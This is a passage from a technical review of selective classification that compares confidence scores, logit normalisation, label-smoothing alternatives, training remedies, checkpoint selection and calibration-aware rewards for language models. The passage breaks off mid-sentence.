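The exact value of p hardly matters as long as it is high enough. Setting p to 5 or 6 for every model gave an average improvement of 0.068, almost as much as tuning it for each one did. With p = 2, the value earlier researchers used for normalising logits during training, the improvement was only 0.015. So the main use of the labels is to decide whether to use the new score for a given model.

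That decision can't be made safely from unlabelled outputs. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a similar choice, between the highest score a system gives to any candidate and the gap between that score and the next highest. Suppose the two vary independently from case to case. In one world, an answer is right exactly when the gap is above its median. In another, it is right exactly when the top score is above its median. The system's outputs are the same in both worlds, as is its accuracy of 50%. But accepting the half of cases with the largest gaps selects only right answers in the first world and does no better than chance in the second, while accepting the half with the highest top scores does the reverse. The same reasoning applies to the MSP and a normalised score whenever they would accept different halves of the cases.

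Cattelan and Silva found that models which give many answers an MSP above 0.999 tend to gain little from repair after training, while less confident models tend to gain a lot. An engineer can check a model's MSPs without labels, but the proof means that the pattern could fail for a new model.

### Images unlike the tuning set

A score tuned on one kind of image might fail on another, so Cattelan and Silva tuned it on ordinary ImageNet images and tested it on two variants. ImageNetV2 is a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original test images, and ImageNet-C contains the original images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity.

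Models that improved on ImageNet improved about as much on ImageNetV2. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.8% on ImageNet to 69.8% on ImageNetV2 and to 58.9% at the second level of corruption. The next table shows how many images the model could answer while keeping its accuracy at 80.8%.

| Test images | Coverage with MSP | Coverage with logit normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 76.2% | 78.7% |
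| ImageNet-C, second level | 52.3% | 58.6% |

The normalised AURC of all the models got worse on the new images, even after the repair. Cattelan and Silva attribute this to the drop in accuracy, because less accurate models also have a worse normalised AURC on ordinary images, and the results on the altered images continue the same trend.

These coverages assume a threshold that suits the altered images. The study shows that the new ranking remains useful when the images change, but an engineer who set the threshold on ordinary images would still have to check the error rate on the altered ones.

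### Why it works on smoothed networks

Xia and colleagues offer a short proof to explain why the method helped their smoothed networks but not the others. When the logits are all positive and not all equal, adding the same positive amount to each one leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the normalised maximum, unless the logits are centred first.

Take logits of 4, 2 and 1 for one image and 6, 4 and 3 for another. The gaps between them are the same, so both images have an MSP of 0.84. With p = 2, the normalised maximum is 4/√21 = 0.87 for the first image and 6/√61 = 0.77 for the second. To see why, write the score as

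score = 1 / (Σₖ (zₖ/z_max)ᵖ)^(1/p)

The score depends on the size of each logit as a fraction of the largest. If the logits are 4, 2 and 1, adding 2 to each raises the second fraction from 2/4 to 4/6 and the third from 1/4 to 3/6. This increases the sum and lowers the score.

In a network trained with label smoothing, the largest logit tends to be higher for errors than for correct answers with the same maximum softmax probability (MSP), so logit normalisation moves the errors down the ranking.

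However, centring cancels a uniform shift. Both sets of logits become 1.67, −0.33 and −1.33, so the two images get the same score. The argument would also fail without centring, because the logits in these networks already average almost exactly zero. For a smoothed ResNet-50, the mean was about 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.001 across images. If two images have the same softmax probabilities and their logits both average zero, their logits must be identical.

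The explanation therefore has to rely on a different version, which Xia and colleagues give in an appendix. In it, only the top few logits rise and the rest stay the same. The table shows an example with a thousand classes, in which both sets of logits average zero.

| | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Three largest logits | 10, 8, 7 | 12, 10, 9 |
| Each of the other 997 logits | −0.03 | −0.03 |
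| MSP | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Normalised maximum, p = 5 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The MSP ranks the second image higher, and the normalised maximum ranks it lower. Given the pattern in smoothed networks, the second answer is more likely to be the wrong one. If it is, normalisation has correctly ranked it below the first.

Measurements support this version, though it isn't a theorem. In a ResNet-50 trained with α = 0.2, the low logits varied much less between images than the high ones, and fewer than ten logits dominated both the softmax and the norm. Xia and colleagues also sorted the test images into groups with similar MSPs. In almost every group, the normalised maximum fell as the largest logit rose.

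It also makes sense that networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy gain little from normalisation, since their right and wrong answers have similar largest logits at the same MSP.

### Probability on unlikely classes

Cattelan and Silva explain the improvement differently. They think poor rankings come from underconfidence, and in particular from too much probability on classes that have almost no chance of being right. They had expected the cause to be overconfidence, which normalisation would reduce, but they found that the models with the most confident answers already ranked their errors well.

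In a thousand-class softmax, a centred logit near zero adds little to the sum, but hundreds of them can add a lot. In EfficientNet-B3, the logits ranked 100th or lower together contributed twice as much to the sum as the strongest rival. After normalisation, their combined contribution was 0.024 times that of the strongest rival, because normalisation raises each logit to the fifth or sixth power, which makes those near zero negligible.

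Xia and colleagues consider this account incomplete because a model can be underconfident in general without any harm to the ranking. Explaining the repair requires saying how right and wrong answers differ, and Cattelan and Silva suggest only that models may be underconfident on some groups of images.

The criticism is fair, but the two accounts are more compatible than it implies. In the example with a thousand classes, the 997 unlikely classes hold 3.6% of the probability for the first image and only 0.5% for the second, because the second image's top logits are higher. If the low logits stay near zero, lowering the top logits moves probability to the unlikely classes. Smoothing lowers the top logit most when an answer is likely to be right, so it also puts the most excess probability on unlikely classes in those cases, and their MSP drops when it should have stayed high.

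The gap between the two largest logits ignores all other classes, so using it as the confidence score helps show how much of the repair comes from ignoring unlikely classes. In the example, the gap is 2 for both images, which removes the second image's false advantage without penalising it further. Across the 84 models, the gap gave about four fifths of the average improvement from logit normalisation, and for EfficientNet-V2-XL it gave nine tenths. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from ignoring unlikely classes, and the extra penalty on high top logits may account for the rest.

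How much a model gains from logit normalisation also bears on the dispute over whether the vision transformers that ranked errors best were trained with label smoothing. ViT-L/16-384, which had the highest AUROC in the survey, gained nothing, and neither did the two ViTs trained with SAM. In that respect, all three behave like networks trained without smoothing. Logit normalisation did improve the normalised AURC of torchvision's own ViT-L/16, whose training recipe uses smoothing, from 0.225 to 0.166.

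This is only indirect evidence, because logit normalisation can also help a network trained without label smoothing. Cattelan and Silva trained a VGG19 on CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy and simple cropping and flipping, and they mention neither smoothing nor mixup. Logit normalisation still gave the best results of the scores they compared. However, it did not help the DenseNet that Xia and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 without smoothing. Smoothing is therefore a well-supported cause of the problem that normalisation repairs, but probably not the only one.

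### Whether accuracy decides everything else

The study's boldest claim is that, after the repair, accuracy almost entirely determines how well a classifier performs when it can abstain. If so, an engineer could go back to choosing models by accuracy alone. Cattelan and Silva base this claim on 84 models, whose rankings by AURC and by accuracy were almost perfectly correlated once each model used its best confidence score.

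That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because AURC depends heavily on accuracy, however good or bad the ranking is. The models' accuracies ranged from 56.5% for AlexNet to 88.6% for a large ViT. Even if AlexNet ranked its answers perfectly, its AURC would be about 0.112, worse than the actual AURC of nearly all the other models. Over such a wide range, ordering the models by accuracy would almost order them by AURC, even if the quality of their rankings differed a good deal. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) warns about this kind of confounding and recommends correcting for accuracy when comparing methods that change the training.

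Cattelan and Silva also found the same pattern in the coverage each model could reach at a fixed accuracy. This answers part of the objection, because coverage at a strict limit depends mostly on the order of the confident answers, and overall accuracy affects the upper bound only mildly. If 98% of the accepted answers must be right, a model with perfect ordering reaches 82% coverage if its overall accuracy is 80%, and 87% if its accuracy is 85%. Before the repair, coverage differed far more than that between models, and some couldn't reach the required accuracy at all.

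The normalised AURC is a better test because it corrects for the number of errors. Among models with an accuracy above 80%, it ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44 with the MSP. Using the better of the two scores for each model narrowed the range to 0.15–0.17, which strongly supports the claim.

When two models are about equally accurate, a small difference in normalised AURC can still matter. At around 80% accuracy, improving normalised AURC by 0.02 lowers AURC as much as one extra percentage point of accuracy. ViT-B/16-SAM, for example, was 80.2% accurate and had an AURC of 0.0488 with the plain MSP. EfficientNet-B2 was slightly more accurate, at 80.6%, but its AURC was 0.0499 even after the repair. Accuracy is a good guide for choosing between a model at 75% and one at 85%, but for models less than a point apart, an engineer should compare risk-coverage curves, using each model's best confidence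 score.

Accuracy also limits what a new score can achieve. Jiang and colleagues tested eight small language models on diagnosing very rare diseases, and none put the right disease first in more than 4.6% of cases. If such a model answers one case in ten, at most 46% of those answers can be right, even with a perfect ranking. Reaching a target of 50% while answering as many cases would require a more accurate model.

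### Information lost or only misread

The experiments by Xia and colleagues suggest that smoothing preserves most of the information in the logits that separates right answers from wrong ones. If training had destroyed that information, no function of the logits could restore it. Yet after normalisation, their smoothed networks came close to networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy, and the smoothed ResNet-50 kept its slightly lower error rate at full coverage. On ImageNet, normalisation also restored most of the coverage lost at the 1% error limit, where the smoothed models had been able to answer almost nothing. The logits evidently still contained a good ranking that the MSP failed to capture.

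They only came close, however, and some of the ranking may be impossible to recover. Zhou and colleagues found that smoothing removes detail from a network's features, and a score computed from the logits can't restore it. The method also does little for a network trained without smoothing, even though that network's ordering is still far from perfect. VGG16 has a normalised AURC of 0.18 with the MSP, and none of the scores in the study lowered it noticeably. Part of the remaining gap must come from pictures that are truly ambiguous.

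In the street scenes, the repair missed some confident errors. It greatly reduced the smoothed network's confidence in the stretch of sidewalk that the network had mislabelled as road. In the scene with the median strip, it lowered confidence in errors along the right edge of the strip, but a large group of wrong pixels at the lower left stayed among the most confident predictions, as in the unsmoothed network.

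A network's features may also contain useful information that never reaches its logits. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) compared a new image's features with those of training images the network classified correctly and with those of images it got wrong. An image closer to the misclassified images gets a lower score. They combined this score with the gap between the two largest logits, which they took from earlier work on margins. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) had proposed margin scores of this kind, which also need no new training.

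They tested the scores on EVA, a network trained to classify images, and on a version of CLIP, which classifies an image by matching it to written descriptions. The table gives each model's normalised AURC on ImageNet with the MSP, the gap and the best combination.

| Model | MSP | Gap between the two largest logits | Gap combined with features |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA | 0.256 | 0.161 | 0.155 |
| CLIP | 0.542 | 0.246 | 0.187 |

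For both models, most of the improvement came from using the logits differently. Adding the features then helped EVA very little but cut CLIP's remaining score by about a quarter. On a language task, rating product reviews, the gap scored slightly worse than the MSP, at 0.376 against 0.368, and the best combination with features lowered the score only to 0.354. Heng and Soh did not test logit normalisation, which might have given CLIP part of the improvement that came from the features.

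## The view that training itself has to change

A new confidence score can only use information that the trained network already provides. Some researchers therefore want to improve the ranking of errors during training, by changing the loss, the labels, the optimiser or the number of networks. Rabanser and Papernot make the theoretical case by tracing the gap between a real selective classifier and a perfect ordering to five sources, and then test which methods reduce that gap.

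### Five sources of the gap

At any coverage, the gap is the accuracy a perfect ordering would reach on the answered cases minus the accuracy the system does reach. Averaged over all coverages, it equals the excess AURC. Rabanser and Papernot show that the gap is at most the sum of five terms:

| Term | What it measures | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | How often even the best possible answer would be wrong, among the cases answered | Repeated or cleaner labels |
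| Limited capacity | How much less likely the model's answers are to be right than the best possible ones, among the same cases | Larger models, pretraining, distillation |
| Ranking error | Accuracy lost by answering the highest-scoring cases instead of those most likely to be right | Ensembles, scores that use the network's features |
| Finite data | Chance variation in a test set of limited size | More test cases |
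| Optimisation and shift | Training that stops short of the lowest loss, and test data unlike the training data | Better schedules, adaptation to new data |

The proof places an imaginary system between the perfect ordering and the real system. The imaginary system uses the same classifier as the real one but answers only the cases where that classifier is most likely to be right. The drop in accuracy from the imaginary system to the real one is the ranking error. The drop from the perfect ordering to the imaginary system comes from noise and limited capacity, which cause errors that no score could have identified.

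Suppose a model always gives the best possible answer, which is right 90% of the time on half the cases and 70% of the time on the other half. At 50% coverage, a perfect ordering, which puts every right answer ahead of every wrong one, would give 100% accuracy. Ranking cases by their true chance of being right would give 90%. A real system whose scores don't separate the two halves gets 80%. It falls 20 points short of the perfect ordering, 10 because of noise and 10 because of poor ranking.

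The bound for this system is 30 points, though. It includes 20 points for noise among the cases the system answered, which is that high because the system answered too many hard ones, and another 10 for ranking, so it counts bad ranking twice. The five terms therefore don't divide the gap into shares, and an engineer can't use them to tell how much a given remedy would recover.

The capacity term in the table also differs slightly from the published formula. For two classes, Rabanser and Papernot compare the model's chance of being right with the probability of class 1, but they should compare it with the probability of the more likely class. If every input has a 10% chance of belonging to class 1 and the model always predicts class 1, the published terms add up to 0.1, which is less than the gap of 0.9 at 5% coverage. With the table's definition, the terms add up to 0.9 and the bound holds.

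The finite-data term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases. With the constants in the proof, an average over 10,000 cases is within about 1.5 percentage points of its true value at 95% confidence. At 10% coverage, only 1,000 answers remain, and the margin grows to about 5 points.

The terms also affect one another, since fitting the data better tends to lower both the capacity term and the ranking error. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that this makes it hard to say which term a training method has improved, especially if the method also changes accuracy.

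### Testing the terms

They varied the sources of the gap separately where they could. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, more noise lowered the accuracy-coverage curve, and a model too simple to follow the crescents had a larger gap than a small neural network. On CIFAR-100, larger networks came closer to a perfect ordering. The gap also widened when they corrupted the test images and when they tested a cancer detector on images from another hospital.

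However, a smaller gap doesn't always mean a better ranking, because the excess AURC also changes with accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot tested two sizes of Google's language model Gemma 3 on two sets of multiple-choice questions, ARC-Challenge and MMLU. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Questions | Model size | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Normalised AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
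| ARC-Challenge | 4 billion parameters | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.35 |
| ARC-Challenge | 12 billion parameters | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | 4 billion parameters | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | 12 billion parameters | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.37 |

They conclude that extra capacity narrows the gap, and the excess AURC fell by a fifth or more. But the normalised AURC, which corrects for the number of errors, stayed the same or got slightly worse, so the larger model made fewer mistakes but was no better at ranking them.

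The result for label noise is more convincing. On the quarter of MMLU questions where people and language models agreed least, the smaller model's excess AURC was 0.316, compared with 0.018 on the easiest quarter. A random ordering can't have an excess AURC above 0.368 at any accuracy, so the normalised AURC on the noisy questions must have been at least 0.86, which means the model's confidence was nearly useless for finding errors there.

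The most important comparison for the training view used the same three CIFAR-100 networks on which Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling barely changed the gap. Self-adaptive training narrowed the gap slightly, and ensembles of five networks trained from different random starts narrowed it most.

Even an ensemble's ranking of its answers by confidence can be far from perfect. The ensemble of small convolutional networks had an excess AURC of 0.065, which means its accuracy, averaged across coverages, was 6.5 points lower than a perfect ranking would have given. Its ECE was only 0.019, so an engineer who looked at calibration alone would have seen little to improve.

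They also trained a second, small network to predict from a ResNet-18's features whether each of its answers would be wrong. If this predictor identifies errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the features contain information about errors that the confidence score lacks. On CIFAR-10, the predictor improved little on the confidence scores of any method. On CIFAR-100, it improved a lot on those of the ordinary network, with or without temperature scaling, but almost not at all on those of self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On photographs of 196 car models, the gain was small only for the ensemble.

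The measure was squared error, which also rewards better calibration, so part of the gain over the plain MSP may come from calibration rather than ranking. The gain over the temperature-scaled network is better evidence of improved ranking. It also gives some support to the opposing view, because the predictor extracted the missing information from a network that had not been retrained. This required labelled images that the classifier hadn't seen, a fifth of the training set in this experiment.

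### Ensembles and self-adaptive training

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks. This changes how answers rank by confidence, because networks tend to disagree about doubtful images. Suppose five networks each give "wolf" a probability of 0.85 for one picture, and 0.99, 0.99, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.30 for a second. The first network ranks the second picture higher, at 0.99 against 0.85, but the ensemble ranks it lower, at 0.73 against 0.85. The ensemble takes five times as much training as a single network, and all five networks must run on every input.

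Self-adaptive training needs only one network. Huang, Zhang and Zhang introduced it in 2020. After a period of ordinary training, the program keeps a target t for each training image. The target starts at 1 and moves towards p, the probability the network gives to the labelled class:

new t = 0.9t + 0.1p

In the version for abstention, the network has an extra "abstain" class with probability q, and the loss on each image is

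loss = −t log p − (1 − t) log q

If the network keeps giving the labelled class a probability of 0.2, the target falls to 0.48 after ten updates. If it gives 0.99, the target stays above 0.99. Label smoothing would soften both labels equally, but here only the doubtful image gets a soft label, so training no longer forces the network to be confident about it. Softening labels is evidently not harmful in itself, and its effect depends on whether the softening follows the difficulty of the image.

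*Towards Better Selective Classification* (Feng et al., 2023) found that the network's plain MSP is a better confidence score at test time than the one the method was built to supply, a low probability for "abstain". The same was true of Deep Gamblers, which also adds an abstain class, and SelectiveNet, which has a separate output for deciding whether to answer. The paper concluded that such methods do well because the training produces a better classifier, not because of their purpose-built abstention outputs.

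This objection applies to only one kind of training remedy, and changing the loss may still improve the network. But a study that compares a new method's own score with the MSP of an ordinary network changes both the training and the score, and Feng's result suggests that people credited the score for gains that came from the training.

### Flat minima

Zhu and colleagues changed the optimiser to search for flat minima of the loss, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. At a flat minimum, such changes should rarely turn a right answer into a wrong one. Zhu and colleagues infer that right answers there must have a comfortable margin, and so should be easier to tell from errors by their confidence.

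Their method combines two ways of finding flat minima. One is SAM, the optimiser behind some of the best-ranking vision transformers. With w for the weights and g for the gradient of the loss, SAM takes a trial step of length ρ uphill and measures the gradient there:

gradient used = gradient of the loss at w + ρg/‖g‖

It then goes back to w and updates the weights with that gradient, which steers training away from narrow valleys. The other technique, stochastic weight averaging, averages the weights from many points late in training.

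With a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the combination ranked errors better than CRL, a ranking loss that was the strongest earlier method. Zhu and colleagues report that the combination lowers confidence in wrong answers while keeping it high for right ones. Researchers developed both techniques to improve accuracy on new data, so an engineer need not give up accuracy to try them.

The link between flatness and ranking is still a hypothesis. A margin that protects right answers would also protect confident wrong ones, and it is unclear from the argument which effect would be larger. Other evidence is mixed. ViTs trained with SAM ranked their errors well in the survey of 523 models, but label smoothing still harmed the small ViT that Xia and colleagues trained with SAM.

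### Training on the ranking itself

CRL, short for correctness ranking loss, works on pairs of training images. For each image, the program records c, the share of past epochs in which the network classified it correctly. If image i has a better record than image j, the pair adds this penalty to the cross-entropy:

penalty = max(0, (cᵢ − cⱼ) − (confidenceᵢ − confidenceⱼ))

Suppose the network got one image right in 90% of epochs and another in 50%, and now gives them confidences of 0.8 and 0.7. The success rates differ by 0.4 and the confidences by 0.1, so the penalty is 0.3. Training can lower the penalty by moving the confidences further apart.

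The record of past epochs is useful even when a large network ends up classifying almost every training image correctly, because an image it learned late still has a worse record than one it learned early. Zhu and colleagues point out that ConfidNet, an earlier method that trains a second network to recognise the first one's training errors, fails in this case because few errors are left to learn from. At the time of their review, they knew of only two methods that could detect errors better than the ordinary MSP, and CRL was one of them.

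CRL adds the ranking penalty to the cross-entropy. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power*, explain why training on the ranking alone can stall. They study a related two-class problem, in which a network should score every positive case, such as a diseased scan, above every negative one. Their AUC therefore measures how well the network ranks positive cases above negative ones, not right answers above wrong ones.

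Each update in such training averages over all pairs of B positive and B negative cases. If the corrections from badly misordered pairs cancel out, the average update is close to zero even though many errors remain. Training then depends on random differences between batches to escape this state. Their variance normally shrinks in proportion to 1/B, but here it can shrink almost in proportion to 1/B². The minimum escape time is then on the order of B² instead of B, which is about 64 times longer for a batch of 64 positives and 64 negatives. In a simulation, 76% of runs escaped in the available time with the usual variance and 3% with the smaller one.

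Starting with cross-entropy helps. If a positive case scores at least M below a negative one, then either the positive has a score of −M/2 or less or the negative has a score of M/2 or more. Cross-entropy penalises both. Chen and colleagues use this to prove that

share of pairs misordered by at least M ≤ cross-entropy / log(1 + exp(M/2))

where the cross-entropy is the sum of the average losses on the two classes. If it has fallen to 0.2, at most 9.4% of pairs can be misordered by 4 or more. Their experiments on sixteen image and language tasks support the account. Pretrained models that they fine-tuned with a small number of trainable weights had less need of the cross-entropy phase, since they already started from a good position.

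The choice of ranking loss matters too. The hinge loss gives equal weight to every pair that violates the required margin, so a slightly misordered pair counts as much as a badly misordered one. Of the five standard losses Chen and colleagues compare, only the squared hinge gives more weight to worse violations and none to pairs that are already well separated.

When a classifier is trained to rank its right answers above its wrong ones, the two groups keep changing as it learns. AUROC, which measures this ranking, can also rise while accuracy falls, so a network trained on it alone could become a worse classifier. Both problems are reasons to keep the cross-entropy loss and use a ranking term only as a supplement.

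*Selective classification using a robust meta-learning approach* (2022) learns a weight for each training example instead of using pairs. An inner loop trains the classifier on the weighted examples, and an outer loop adjusts the weights according to results on a validation set. Each method's score is the area under its accuracy-rejection curve, multiplied by 100, so higher is better. On CIFAR-100 the method scored 93.2, compared with 91.35 for temperature scaling, and on a hundred-class version of ImageNet it scored 94.5, compared with 92.25. On full ImageNet it scored 88.2, while the best of four competing methods scored 87.5, even with part of the new method's validation objective added. The gains are clear over several runs, but the measure rises with accuracy as well as with ranking, so they don't show how much better the weighted networks were at finding their own errors.

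### MaxSup as a replacement for smoothing

A team that uses label smoothing for its accuracy might prefer a substitute without the side effect. MaxSup, the loss that Zhou and colleagues propose, replaces the smoothing term with

α(z_max − average of all K logits)

Label smoothing's penalty uses the correct class's logit where MaxSup's uses z_max, the largest logit. The two penalties are identical when the network's answer is right. When the answer is wrong, label smoothing lowers the correct class's logit, while MaxSup lowers the logit of the wrong class the network chose.

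MaxSup adds the same downward push to the largest logit whether the answer is right or wrong, which removes the imbalance that Xia and colleagues blamed for the damage. In the earlier gradient example, the likelier and the riskier answer therefore move apart as fast as they do with ordinary cross-entropy, without the 10% slowdown that smoothing causes.

The published results are good on accuracy and calibration. The last column is for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 images with added corruption.

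| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy, ImageNet | DeiT-Small accuracy, ImageNet | ECE, corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.41% | 74.39% | 0.260 |
| Label smoothing | 76.91% | 76.08% | 0.158 |
| MaxSup | 77.69% | 76.49% | 0.145 |

MaxSup also kept more of the variation within each class than smoothing did. Its ImageNet features classified CIFAR-10 with 81.0% accuracy, almost as well as those of the network trained with plain cross-entropy. But Zhou and colleagues didn't measure the ranking of errors. They report no AUROC, AURC or risk-coverage curve, so the claim that MaxSup would help a system that abstains rests on the gradient argument.

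Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, MaxSup and label smoothing are the same loss, so any harm that smoothing does at that stage would remain. For instance, if logits that cluster around a single best value hurt the ranking of easy images, MaxSup would not prevent that harm.

MaxSup can also rank doubtful answers in the wrong order even with a perfect fit, which smoothing does not do. If the two most likely classes have true probabilities within α of each other, the loss is lowest when the model gives them equal probabilities. Suppose the three most likely classes have true probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 for one image, and 0.52, 0.30 and 0.18 for another. With α = 0.1 and a thousand classes, the best-fitting MSPs are 0.425 and 0.420, so the first image ranks higher although its answer is less likely to be right. A strict system would reject both answers, so the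 wrong order matters mainly at high coverage.

### Which checkpoint to keep

A training run produces many versions of a network, called checkpoints, and the choice of which one to keep can change the ranking of errors without any change to the loss. For example, a two-class task might have 100 validation cases and three checkpoints, each of which gives one confidence to half of its answers and a lower confidence to the other half.

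| Checkpoint | More confident half | Less confident half | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 45 of 50 right at 0.90 | 40 of 50 right at 0.80 | 85% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Middle | 49 of 50 right at 0.99 | 37 of 50 right at 0.97 | 86% | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Late | 46 of 50 right at 0.999 | 42 of 50 right at 0.98 | 88% | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The last column gives the refinement loss in its cross-entropy form, which is the cross-entropy after each confidence is replaced with the share of right answers at that confidence. Stopping at the best accuracy selects the late checkpoint, stopping at the lowest cross-entropy selects the early one, and stopping at the lowest refinement loss selects the middle one. At 50% coverage, the middle checkpoint gets 2% of its answers wrong, compared with 10% for the early checkpoint and 8% for the late one.

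The usual rules reject the middle checkpoint because it is overconfident, which is easy to correct afterwards. Berta and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, where they show that calibration and refinement are best at different points in training, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss is a compromise between them. They advise choosing the checkpoint with the best refinement and calibrating it later. To estimate refinement, one can fit a temperature at each checkpoint and compare the resulting cross-entropies.

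If the probabilities matter, stopping at the lowest refinement loss is better than stopping at the best accuracy, and it takes little extra work. But it doesn't directly target the ranking of errors. Refinement loss also falls when a network becomes more accurate, so a checkpoint with fewer errors can be chosen even if it ranks them worse.

Another option is to compare checkpoints saved during training. *Selective Classification via Training Dynamics*, a method developed in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, checks how stable the checkpoints' predictions are for each new input. If the predicted class kept changing, the system treats the final answer as doubtful. The method needs only one training run and doesn't change the loss, so a team can apply it to any network whose checkpoints it has kept. However, checkpoints from one run tend to settle around a single minimum, so they can disagree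 in fewer ways than separately trained networks, which reach different minima.

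## Whether the problem extends beyond label smoothing and image classifiers

Label smoothing is one of many techniques that engineers adopt because they raise accuracy. Some of the others, such as mixup, also worsened the ranking of errors in controlled tests. Strong label smoothing did some harm on tabular data and film reviews as well as on images. But distillation usually improved the ranking, so a technique that raises accuracy doesn't have to damage it.

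A weaker claim could still hold widely. If people train or select a model only by how many answers it gets right, nothing in that process stops its confidence scores from getting worse at separating wrong answers from right ones. Researchers have mostly measured this effect, without explaining it, in image classifiers that must withstand attacks. They have also looked for it in language models, and for those trained by reward, simple algebra shows where the incentive fails.

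### Training against attacks

An adversarial attack changes an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier answer wrongly. The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images so that it learns to resist them. Researchers mostly compare defences by accuracy under attack. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, also measured how well a system could reject its remaining errors.

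Sournac and colleagues compared seven training methods on CIFAR-10 with the same network, training budget and attack limit, using three random seeds and four kinds of data augmentation. Their main test was AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. The table shows five of the methods with the simplest augmentation, with every figure multiplied by 100. AT is ordinary adversarial training. AWP also perturbs the network's weights during training. TRADES and IKL-AT penalise differences between the network's outputs for an image and for its attacked version. EV-AT is the method they propose.

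| Method | Accuracy under attack | AUROC | AUGRC | Part of AUGRC due to ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 51.63 | 97.49 | 12.32 | 0.63 |
| AT-AWP | 53.57 | 96.56 | 11.64 | 0.86 |
| TRADES-AWP | 55.85 | 93.88 | 11.26 | 1.51 |
| IKL-AT | 56.18 | 93.21 | 11.27 | 1.67 |
| EV-AT | 55.38 | 96.98 | 10.70 | 0.75 |

IKL-AT was the most accurate under attack, but EV-AT had the best (lowest) AUGRC. The last column comes from Traub and colleagues' formula, which splits AUGRC into a part fixed by accuracy and a part that also depends on AUROC. With the same accuracy and AT's AUROC, IKL-AT would have had an AUGRC of about 10.2, lower than EV-AT's.

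Under attack, IKL-AT and TRADES-AWP had the lowest AUGRC of all the earlier methods, because their higher accuracy more than made up for their poorer ranking. These figures come from Sournac and colleagues and don't support their description of the two methods as comparatively weak on AUGRC. In the average over clean and attacked images and all four augmentations, however, IKL-AT's higher accuracy didn't make up for its poorer ranking. It was more accurate than AT, at 69.9% against 68.05%, but had a slightly worse AUGRC, at 8.00 against 7.85.

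The poorer ranking matters more to a system with a strict error limit. With another augmentation, AugMix, IKL-AT could answer only 23% of the attacked images at a 5% error limit. A perfect ranking of the same predictions would have let it answer about 60%.

The four methods with a low AUROC all learn the labels from the original images, using cross-entropy, and use the attacked images to keep the network's outputs consistent. Higher accuracy isn't what lowers the AUROC. Plain TRADES had an AUROC of 93.0 with an accuracy of only 52.9%, and a variant called TRADES-EMFF had 93.2 with 50.4%.

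EV-AT also penalises inconsistent outputs, yet its AUROC is high, so that penalty can't be the whole cause. EV-AT differs in how it forms probabilities. For each class the network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ, which is zero or more, and

pₖ = (eₖ + 1) / Σⱼ (eⱼ + 1)

With ten classes and no evidence for the others, evidence of 90 for "dog" gives it a probability of 0.91, while evidence of 9 gives it only 0.53. The loss on the original images rewards evidence for the correct class and penalises evidence for the others. When Sournac and colleagues replaced this loss with cross-entropy, accuracy under attack fell only from 56.2% to 55.2%, but AUROC fell from 95.9 to 93.1, about the level of the older methods. The loss on the original images seems to matter for AUROC, but nobody has derived why, whereas Xia and colleagues did so for label smoothing.

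Another test changed only the goal of the attacks used in training. Training with attacks that raised the cross-entropy gave 54.9% accuracy under attack and an AUROC of 98.4. Training with attacks that distorted the evidence gave 56.2% and 95.9. The AUGRC was almost the same for both, at about 10.6. Someone choosing by accuracy under attack would pick the second version without seeing that it ranks its errors less well.

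How the methods compare also depends on the attack. With Cutout, an augmentation that masks part of each image, AT and IKL-AT had nearly equal AUGRCs under AutoAttack, at 12.20 and 12.14. Under PGD-100, which alters the image in a hundred small steps, IKL-AT was clearly better, at 14.06 against 15.54 for AT. EV-AT had the lowest AUGRC under both attacks. With Cutout it was also the most accurate method under AutoAttack, so a method can both resist attacks and rank its errors well.

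### Rewards that count only right answers

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program compares the answer with the known correct answer. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of output that earned rewards.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, argue that giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise encourages overconfident guessing. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p, so a guess with a 5% chance has an expected reward of 0.05, while admitting doubt gets 0. The reward is also the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer, and for a confident error as for a hesitant one.

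Image classifiers have some protection against this, because cross-entropy gives a confident error a very high loss. The right-or-wrong reward has no such penalty. Suppose a model is often asked questions with two plausible answers, one right 60% of the time and the other 40%. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Under the reward, a model that answers with those probabilities gets an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, but one that always gives the more likely answer gets 0.6. Training therefore pushes the probability of the more likely answer towards 1. If this happens on both easy and doubtful questions, the probabilities no longer distinguish them.

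### Paying for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues propose a different reward, which they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model must state a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier penalty. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². For an answer with a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

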